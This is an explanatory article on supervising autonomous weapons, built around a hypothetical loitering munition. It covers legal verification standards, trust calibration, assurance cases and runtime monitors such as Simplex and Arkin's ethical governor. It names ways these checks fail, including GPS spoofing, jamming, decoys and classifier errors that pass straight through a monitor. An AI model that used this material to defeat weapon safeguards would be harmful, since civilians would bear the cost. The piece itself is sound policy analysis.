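# Whether human supervisors can understand, verify and trust autonomous weapons

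## What a supervisor cannot know about an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The United States Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, covering any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Many military drones are not autonomous weapons under this definition, because a pilot steers them and fires their missiles from a distance. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (AI).

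*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon selects what to strike. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar signals, and the weapon applies force when the measurements match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon chooses a profile rather than a specific object, so they probably will not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

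Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The ICRC counts landmines among them, along with some close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles. Except for mines, militaries have mostly limited them to narrow tasks, such as attacking missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as armed forces add AI and widen the range of targets. States have argued for more than a decade about whether the weapons need their own treaty. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group two more years and left open whether any resulting rules will be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

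### Approving, watching and releasing

The supervisor of an autonomous weapon is anyone who releases it, watches it or can stop it, including the commander who authorises its use. A supervisor is "in the loop" if each strike needs their approval. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning that it can attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A supervisor "on the loop" watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it, but the strike goes ahead if they do nothing. "Off the loop" means that nobody can intervene after release, perhaps because the weapon has no radio link or the link has failed.

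The same machine can operate with different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must still approve each attack. In Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, which would make them fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this. An outsider cannot tell how much a person controls by looking at the aircraft, because that depends on software settings and rules of use.

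Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon now anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

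### A loitering munition over a ten-kilometre box

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor oversees a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then attacks. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves in the attack, but this one carries several small warheads and can strike more than once.

An army unit sends the weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles within a 10-by-10-kilometre area for 30 minutes. Its constraints also allow at most two strikes, and none within 200 metres of any building on a list of hospitals, schools and shelters. An officer at a ground station authorises the flight, watches a map and live video, and can cancel an attack while the radio link works.

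At the moment of release, the officer knows the limits and has a recent picture of what is in the box, but does not know which vehicle the munition will strike, in which minute, or who will be standing next to it. The weapon needs only a clock to keep to the half hour and a counter to keep to the two strikes. To observe the box and the 200 metres, it needs accurate navigation. To restrict its strikes to armoured vehicles, it needs a classifier, the software that sorts what the sensors register into categories. The forbidden circle around one building covers about 0.13 square kilometres, so a list of fifty buildings would close off only about 6 per cent of the box, and in the rest only the classifier would keep the munition from striking a bus.

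This ignorance matters legally. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would do civilians disproportionate harm, and take precautions to protect them. As the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the law, a commander must judge in advance that every strike the weapon could make would comply, wherever in its area of operation and whenever the strike might occur.

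### Five sources of doubt

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons lists the causes of their failures. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the list when the directive first appeared, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found it again in the 2023 revision. The causes include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. These five matter most to an officer who wants to know whether the weapon will stay within its limits.

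If people specify a limit badly, the munition can stay within every limit as written and still do what the officer meant to rule out. The list of buildings may be three weeks old, and a clinic may have moved into a cellar since. A limit that allows attacks on armoured vehicles also allows an attack on an armoured ambulance. *Just Security* describes a harder case. Reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks, and a commander sends a drone swarm to attack it. Twenty minutes later the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks presumed to have belonged to it. Nobody yet knows how to specify some limits. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, reports that attempts to turn rules of engagement and IHL into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method exists for reproducing the judgement of proportionality.

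The sensors or the classifier may misread the scene, for example by matching a combine harvester with a hot engine to the profile of a tank. Even if the munition correctly identifies a tank, a navigation error of 250 metres can lead it to strike the tank beside a hospital. The ICRC divides the weapon's performance into the design of the target profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the technology that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. A fault in any of these can make a well-designed limit on the weapon ineffective.

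Conditions in the box may differ from those in training and testing. Testers can measure how often the classifier mistakes a harvester for a tank, but only on particular ground in particular weather. The measured error rate may not hold in a box with snow, smoke and a column of refugees on the road. Cools and Maathuis call such systems "brittle" because they struggle with tasks only slightly different from those their designers had in mind. More data will not fully solve this, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, because war itself obstructs the collection of realistic data. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, says that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem that a complex system might meet in a complex environment. That claim is more defensible than the one Arthur Holland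 Michel made when he wrote UNIDIR's study of the problem. He called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which, taken literally, would make testing pointless. The summary adds that parts of a system can interact with one another, or with other autonomous systems, and produce effects nobody planned.

An enemy may deceive or jam the munition. Soldiers can build decoys, or cover a tank so that it no longer looks like one. A false satellite signal can shift the munition's estimate of its own position, and the box shifts with it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the officer can no longer cancel and goes from being on the loop to off it. Unlike bad weather, an enemy searches for the conditions in which the weapon fails and then creates them, so a low average error rate is less reassuring than it would be in peacetime. The ICRC concludes that armed conflict makes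 these weapons inherently less reliable. Jamming is also a reason to want autonomy. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous, can operate where radio control is impossible.

Finally, a software update can alter the classifier between missions, and the officer's experience and the test record then apply to an older version. Updates are likely to become more frequent. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon instruction of September 2026 calls for continuous delivery of software and makes operational testing part of the process (DOW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name). The instruction covers the department's software generally, not weapons specifically. A weapon that continues to learn after release is a more serious problem, because it may apply force in circumstances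 that nobody foresaw at launch. The ICRC considers that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already unlawful.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a supervisor's willingness to rely on the weapon without checking everything it does, while trustworthiness is how fit the weapon is for that reliance, whatever anyone believes about it. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) describes a British research programme that aims for systems both "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Achieving one of these does not guarantee the other. Suppose one model of the munition breaks a limit on 1 flight in 1,000 and another model on 1 flight in 20. An officer who relies on both equally trusts at least one of them too much or too little.

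Over-trust means relying on the weapon more than is warranted. The officer sees on the video that a vehicle is close to a house, assumes that the munition has measured the distance, and does not cancel the strike. This is over-trust even if the house happens to be empty. The error can cause irreversible harm to anyone near the vehicle. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

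The opposite error is under-trust, where the officer cancels attacks that are sound, watches this munition so closely that other duties go undone, or leaves it on the ground and sends a crew forward under fire. Krause notes that armed forces that give a capable system too little leeway miss opportunities to use it well. These losses are hard to see because a cancelled strike leaves no wreckage to investigate.

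An officer who cancels more often will make fewer errors of over-trust but more of under-trust, so general caution does not solve the problem. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the weapon's trustworthiness. Marijan calls this essential in *Trust by Design?*, an analysis of military AI. Trust also has to be calibrated for each component and set of conditions. The officer may be right to rely completely on the munition's clock, to rely on its classifier over open fields at noon, and to distrust the same classifier in a village under snow.

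### Six questions about the same weapon

Arguments about what supervisors need depend on six words that writers often use interchangeably. Each word concerns a different question about the munition, and states disagree about what some of the words should require in law.

| Term | Question about the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Can the officer tell, from what it shows and does, what it is about to do and whether it is within its limits? |
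| Transparency | Who can get information about how its makers built and tested it, and how it works? |
| Predictability | How well can the officer foresee its behaviour and effects in this box, this afternoon? |
| Reliability | On how many flights in 1,000, under stated conditions, does it perform as intended? |
| Explainability | Can anyone give the officer a usable reason why it classed this lorry as armoured? |
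| Traceability | After a strike, can investigators reconstruct the data, design choices and decisions behind it? |

A weapon can be legible but not transparent, or the reverse. Suppose the officer's screen marks the vehicle that the munition is about to strike, counts down ten seconds and gives the distance to the nearest listed building. The munition is highly legible, even if its engineers cannot say why the classifier picked that vehicle. A thousand-page file on training data and test results would make it more transparent but would not help the officer in those ten seconds. A weapon can also be more transparent to some people than to others. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes "internal transparency", which concerns what a military's own operators can know, from "external transparency" towards other states and outsiders, and expects secrecy to make the external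 kind much harder to achieve.

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended over many flights, while predictability is how well someone can foresee what it will do on a particular flight. Even if the munition works as intended 999 times in 1,000, the officer cannot know which vehicle it will strike today, because that depends on which vehicles drive through the search area. A munition can also be predictable but unreliable, for example if it drifts north in every strong wind and is used in windy country. Spazian and colleagues stress that predictability also depends on the user and the setting, so an engineer may foresee behavior that surprises the officer.

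In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) adds that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Explainability concerns those reasons, which can be hard to obtain. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, statistical models with so many layers that people cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Marijan points out that some techniques for explaining these networks build a simpler model that only approximates the original.

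Traceability depends more on good records than on understanding how the system works. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's software instruction requires teams that use AI in development to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. From a similar record for the munition, investigators could learn which version of the classifier flew and which data its makers had used, but not why that version mistook a lorry for a tank.

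People who accept all of this still disagree about what would justify the officer in releasing the munition. Some think a supervisor may rely on a weapon without knowing how it works if it has performed as intended often enough in realistic trials. Others rely on limits on place, time, targets and number of strikes, set in advance and tight enough to limit the harm even if the weapon malfunctions. Others demand more, holding that supervisors must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Advocates of prohibition argue that nothing can justify trust in a weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently foresee, and that states should ban such weapons.

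## The view that tested reliability is enough

If good results in realistic trials justify releasing the munition, nobody at the ground station needs to know how the classifier gets from an infrared image to the label "armoured vehicle", just as a pilot who fires a missile doesn't need to understand its guidance software. In Geneva, the United States has similarly argued against a duty to understand how the weapons work.

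The philosopher Wood (2025) sets out much of this argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. The argument starts from the claim that the law of war governs attacks rather than equipment. A hand grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, and the law does not require it to. The person who throws it must tell soldiers from civilians and limit civilian harm. To meet these duties, people need a forecast of what the weapon will do where they plan to use it, and tests provide that forecast. Knowing how the weapon works inside therefore matters only as far as it improves the forecast. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, but Wood denies that this rules out today's autonomous weapons as a class. The question is whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

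Wood tests the argument on a hard case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians on its staff and an office building next door. The centre is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and, given the duty to minimise civilian harm, must prefer it to the bomb.

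Critics can object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that, in the legal sense, only the person who launches the drone carries out an attack, and that person's target is the building.

That answer depends on what counts as the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the particular person or object that the weapon will strike. If so, verifying the building does not verify the cleaner. A commander would also be unable to complete the verification at launch, which the ICRC would require, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will select. Sari divides the verification between operator and machine. A good test record helps to show that the machine's identifications should be believed, but the machine still has to establish during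 the flight that this vehicle is a tank.

### How much doubt the law allows

No weapon passes every test, so this view also requires the law to accept some risk of error, and the law does. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, the law professor Charles Trumbull explains that attackers must make reasonable judgements in good faith from the information they have or should have. They do not break the law merely because civilians die. Commanders who fire long-range conventional weapons accept some of the same uncertainty, since people can move into the target area while the missile is in the air.

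The states that negotiated the rule in the 1970s chose this standard deliberately. According to Sari, one draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute duty, and the final text requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. Lawyers still disagree about how much doubt may remain. The standard in NATO doctrine is "reasonable certainty", while under the ICRC's commentary attackers must seek more information even if their doubt is slight, a standard that Sari describes as widely rejected. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticise treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold. If they are right, no single test score can be the pass mark for every attack.

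Trumbull separates doubt about whether a weapon will identify targets correctly from doubt about when and where it will find them. A weapon may search for tanks over 100 square miles for 24 hours. If it finds one in an open field, civilians are probably absent, but if it finds the same tank on a city street, many people may be nearby. The officer cannot predict which will happen from a test of the classifier alone. To make the forecast that the law requires, the officer therefore has to combine the weapon's test record with knowledge of who lives and travels in the area.

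### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons, meanwhile, performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory false. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, doctors should not prefer an explainable AI system to a more accurate opaque one, provided someone has validated the opaque system for the exact task.

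The argument is strong when applied to weapons. Suppose an opaque classifier would lead the munition to strike a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 attacks, and an explainable one five times. Choosing the explainable classifier would then mean striking four more civilian vehicles, and the people in them, for every 1,000 attacks.

The condition that reliability be tested on the exact task is easy to overlook. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London instead argued that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed care. In the same way, tests showing that a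 classifier reliably finds tanks in a desert do not show that it can reliably tell tanks from tractors in a farming district.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies to London that doctors who cannot explain a decision give their patients less effective and less respectful care, even if the system is reliable. Chan would allow opaque systems for patients whose situation is dire, or where the doctor can independently confirm the result. The argument about respect applies poorly to weapons, because the crew of an ordinary bomber doesn't explain its decisions to people in the target area either. The exception for independent confirmation is more applicable, since an officer with live video can sometimes check what the munition has found.

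Explanations may also improve results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Someone who cares only about performance can accept this, and would add explanations to the munition if trials showed that they reduced officers' errors.

The larger difference between medicine and war is the enemy, since no disease goes looking for the patients that a clinical trial left out.

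### Soldiers, pilots and dogs

People are also opaque and make lethal mistakes. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare the weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives a real example of human error in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

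Cummings proposes that an autonomous weapon that hunts moving targets should have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If it were, armed forces would be obliged to use it. In 2019 Cummings thought machine vision was nowhere near that standard, citing a classifier that failed to recognise a school bus in unusual positions. The proposed standard does not depend on that assessment, which is now seven years old.

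Cummings's example of success is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres. Its record is good evidence that a machine can navigate and strike accurately, but much weaker evidence about munitions that find their own targets, because people choose the Tomahawk's target before launch. People can also choose the wrong target. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, after planners using faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates.

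Armies also rely on assault dogs without being able to inspect the dogs' reasons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, uses this comparison to argue that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. No one is there to read an explanation during a flight that nobody can interrupt. But Wood does not think a test certificate is enough for the user. A handler predicts a dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist could, because the handler has trained with the dog, and Wood wants AI systems to have dedicated handlers who know them just as well.

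This concession matters for the munition because a software update can undo much of that familiarity. The comparison also fails on scale, because a flaw in a classifier affects every munition that carries the same version, while a soldier's bad habit affects only that soldier.

### Tate's case for assurance

A test record does not interpret itself, and different people need different things from it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, offers a way to organise the evidence. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

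- Used correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- Used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are meant to work with it dependably use it correctly.

People may trust a system for poor reasons. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service after its grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no information about the aircraft. For Tate, a system is assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on the risks and benefits. Tate compares the present with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

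Tate recommends reaching that confidence through an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that link each claim about the system to evidence. Engineers already use such cases for safety and cybersecurity. For the munition, one claim might be that it will not strike within 200 metres of a listed building. The argument would have to cover navigation errors, errors in the list and the spread of the blast. Flight trials with false satellite signals could supply part of the evidence. Tate's sources of evidence include checks against design specifications, reliability tests, studies of how people use the system, simulations, mathematical models and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

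Transparency matters in this scheme only as a means. Tate values an explanation when it helps users rely on the system appropriately or gives the authorities more confidence in a specific claim. Engineers, officers and regulators will usually need different explanations.

The condition about users makes Tate's standard stricter than a score for the machine alone. Software for reading medical images helped doctors find more cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection. A munition that did well in tests could likewise fail to improve results in the field if officers cancelled the wrong strikes. Testers therefore have to measure the weapon and its crew together, under realistic conditions. Tate warns that the traditional sequence of development tests, operational tests and field tests will not provide assurance for such teams except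 in the simplest cases.

### When today's conditions differ from the test

The main objection to relying on performance is that a reliability figure holds only for the conditions in which testers measured it. Wood, although broadly sympathetic to autonomous weapons, makes this objection in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. Even a rifle has no single rate of jamming. It jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, more often still in a sandy desert, and less often if the marine using it keeps sand out of the breech. A weapon that worked an hour earlier can become unreliable in a sandstorm. An officer who knows only that a munition succeeded in 99 per cent of trials must still work out whether current conditions resemble those of the trials.

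Trumbull uses a hypothetical weapon to show how a headline accuracy figure can mislead. The weapon loiters over an area and dives into armoured vehicles. It identifies them with 99 per cent accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Suppose it inspects every vehicle once. At a front with 20 armoured vehicles and 2 buses, it would on average pick out 19.8 armoured vehicles and 0.2 buses, so about 1 target in 100 would be a bus. In a town with 2 armoured vehicles and 20 buses, the same weapon would pick out about as many buses as armoured vehicles.

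Defenders of the view reply that testers can state operating limits along with the figure, as an aircraft manual states the crosswinds in which a pilot may land. Trumbull's commander launches the weapon only at night, when school buses are normally empty, and programs it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. A smaller warhead reduces the danger to people near a real target. These measures require a weapon with settings that its operators can adjust. Trumbull links this requirement to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which calls for designs that allow appropriate human judgement. The commander still does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, but has more reason to expect that it will not hit a bus carrying children.

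The reply is sound where the officer can observe the condition that matters. Darkness and distance from a school are easy to check, although in wartime a bus may be carrying evacuees at midnight. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals, are a clearer case. As *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains, they generally lock on to the strongest source in their field of view, whether military or civilian. A commander who knows this can foresee the danger near a civilian radar station even if nobody has tested the missile there.

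But that commander knows how the missile chooses its target, and a neural network may not choose targets by such a simple rule. Without one, the officer depends on testers having found the conditions that cause errors. Trumbull's commander knew to wait for darkness because the tests had included school buses. If the testers had left them out, the commander would have had a figure of 99 per cent and no reason to wait.

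## The view that limits fixed in advance are enough

An officer who doubts the munition's classifier can restrict where, when and how often the munition can attack. On this view, nobody has to foresee which vehicle it will strike or watch it in flight, as long as the limits leave little opportunity for serious mistakes.

### Wood's case for control without contact

In 2013 Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase became central to the debate. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, accepts that people should control these weapons but denies that they must do so during the attack. Such a requirement would rule out every off-the-loop weapon, including anti-missile systems already in service, so Wood regards it as an undeclared ban.

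Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature, although the device switches the heating on and off by itself. If the room is too cold for a visitor with a medical condition, the person who set the thermostat has neglected a duty to the visitor but has not lost control of the device. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people in the policy loop can control a weapon even if nobody is in the firing loop.

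The crudest limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also limit where and when a mission takes place. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it when farmers are unlikely to be out. They would also set the target parameters, such as which sensors must detect a match, how close the match must be and which markings rule out a strike. Tanks on soft ground may cause little vibration, so the users might switch off the seismic sensor there. Where tanks and bulldozers are both present, the users might require a camera to confirm the match.

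Wood then separates systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person hands over the decision. A commander who sends a capable weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 has already made the decision, and the weapon extends the commander's will. If it hits a bulldozer instead, Wood holds that the commander was still in control, because the commander knew the weapon could make such a mistake, took precautions and accepted the remaining risk. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from accepts a similar risk.

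Wood's main example of handing over the decision is software that recommends targets, even though a person approves each strike. The analyst sees the recommendation first, and it influences whatever they consider afterwards. Analysts who believe that the software judges better than they do may defer to it. Wood does not think that all such software has this effect. Still, an officer who approves strikes by reflex may have less control than one who carefully set a drone's limits and can no longer recall it.

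Control in this sense guarantees little about the outcome. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though negligently and criminally. The argument therefore helps settle who is responsible for what the munition does, but it does not show that the munition will stay within its limits or that the officer chose good ones. Wood does not offer it as a case for using these weapons, and adds that responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time. The argument also does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field.

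### Trusting a system and controlling it

Engineers who develop military AI often say their aim is trust, while lawyers and diplomats usually speak of control. McFarland writes in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that trust leaves some uncertainty about what a system will do, whereas control means ensuring that it behaves in a specific way, or at least within tight bounds. McFarland finds almost no mention of trust in the regulatory debate. A 2021 summary of the Geneva talks listed limits on area and duration among the possible forms of control.

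Research on organisations describes two ways trust and control may be related. One may substitute for the other, so that a manager who trusts an employee less imposes more formal checks, or they may reinforce each other. McFarland's proposal is compatible with both. It is that the law should set limits without dictating how engineers meet them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits.

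For the loitering munition, this would mean the officer trusts the classifier to choose among vehicles inside the box but does not have to trust it to keep the munition there. Something other than the classifier must enforce the boundary.

### How a monitor overrides a controller

The simplest tools are a timer, a strike counter and a geofence, which is a stored boundary that software compares with the aircraft's estimated position. If these checks run inside the program that searches for targets, a fault in that program can disable them. Engineers can instead put the checks in a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that can block or override the program. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, calls such a monitor a "trusted base", provided that engineers isolate it properly and its check is enough to ensure safety.

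A monitor of this kind saved a pilot in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the path of a possible recovery with a map of the terrain and acted when little time remained, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce the method.

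The Simplex design applies this method to software that engineers cannot fully verify. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, flies the aircraft and proposes actions. A much simpler backup controller can do little except keep the aircraft safe. The monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the backup could still take over successfully. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this a separation of capability from authority. They write that the monitor can also refuse a single action and leave the advanced controller flying.

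Engineers normally have to show in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres a second and needs a radius of 160 metres to turn. If it heads straight for the edge of the box, it must start turning at least 160 metres away. With an allowance for position errors and for the distance flown between checks, the monitor would have to step in about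 200 metres from the edge. The backup controller could then put the munition into a holding circle inside the box.

Nobody can recall a warhead after release, so the monitor has to check a strike beforehand. Suppose that the munition has made one strike and, 17 minutes into the flight, its advanced controller proposes another. One cycle of the monitor might run like this:

1. The monitor reads the clock, the strike counter and the navigation system, and checks that the readings are recent and plausible. If a reading is missing, it blocks the strike.
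2. It takes in the coordinates of the proposed target and the warhead's flight time, here six seconds.
3. It calculates the situation at impact. This would be the second strike, 17 minutes and 6 seconds into the flight, inside the box and 230 metres from the nearest listed building.
4. It allows for error. The munition's own position could be wrong by 15 metres and its measurement of the target's position by 20, so the true distance could be as little as 195 metres.
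5. It compares the results with the limits. Time, area and number of strikes are acceptable, but 195 metres is less than 200, so it blocks the release.
6. It records the refusal, leaves the counter at one and begins again a fraction of a second later with new readings.

The monitor never checks whether the target is a tank, and at 240 metres it would have allowed the strike. It would have set the counter to two on release, whether or not the warhead exploded, and blocked every later proposal.

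Designers also have to choose what happens when the monitor's inputs fail. The F-16 system does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in charge. An off-the-loop munition has no pilot, so its monitor should block the strike. Unnecessary interventions are also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Officers whose munitions kept blocking sound strikes might likewise want looser limits.

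### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to build a monitor that would enforce the laws of war. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the controller that proposes a strike and the hardware that carries it out.

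The governor first turns sensor data into statements, for example that the target is near a cultural landmark. It then checks these against prohibitions from the law and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the rules for the particular mission. A strike can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor also searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm, and blocks the strike if the expected harm is too great relative to the target's importance.

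Arkin's team tried this in simulation. In one scenario a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. The cemetery lay inside an authorised kill zone, but the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

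The simulations show that software can apply such rules when given an accurate description of a scene. The team did not test whether a weapon could produce that description, but assumed that it could identify targets accurately and estimate the certainty of each identification. The figures for weapon effects and acceptable harm were also hypothetical, and the team used a table matching five levels of military importance to four levels of damage instead of a commander's judgement of proportionality. Arkin told Hyman, who was writing for *Communications of the ACM*, that only the Pentagon could say whether it meant to use the design.

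### What the monitor can check for itself

Some of the ethical governor's checks need only a position or a stored rule, while others need someone or something to recognise a target. The munition's constraints also include both kinds.

| Constraint | What the monitor reads | What could make the check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Clock | A faulty or falsified clock |
| At most two strikes | Counter | A release that the counter misses |
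| 10-by-10-kilometre box | Estimated position | Navigation errors or false signals |
| 200 metres from listed buildings | Estimated positions and a stored list | Position errors or an outdated list |
| Armoured vehicles only | The classifier's output | Any mistake by the classifier |

The officer's confidence in the limits on time, place and number of strikes can rest on a few simple components that engineers can test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify a monitor again when the controller it oversees changes, so the officer can trust the timer as much after an update to the classifier as before.

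Physical limits can make some of these checks unnecessary. If the crew loads two warheads, the munition cannot make a third strike even if the counter fails. Fuel for half an hour also limits how long the munition can fly, but it does not keep it inside the box, because at 40 metres a second it could travel 72 kilometres in that time.

The monitor has no such independent evidence for checking the limit "armoured vehicles only". If it relies on the classifier's output, it will approve a strike on a combine harvester that the classifier has labelled a tank. Zheng and colleagues find the same difficulty in civilian systems, where perception errors carry over into the description of the world that a monitor uses. Engineers can require a minimum confidence score before a strike, but a threshold based on testing does not guarantee that the classifier has identified the target correctly.

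Wood suggests using several kinds of sensor, each of which could veto a strike. How much this helps depends on whether their errors overlap. Suppose an infrared classifier wrongly accepts 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as a target and an acoustic one wrongly accepts 1 in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 1 vehicle in 2,000. But the errors may be related, since a vehicle such as a harvester is both hot and loud. If the acoustic classifier accepts every vehicle that the infrared one wrongly accepts, the combined rate stays at 1 in 100. The officer needs trials of both sensors together to know which figure is closer to the truth, and so depends on the test record again.

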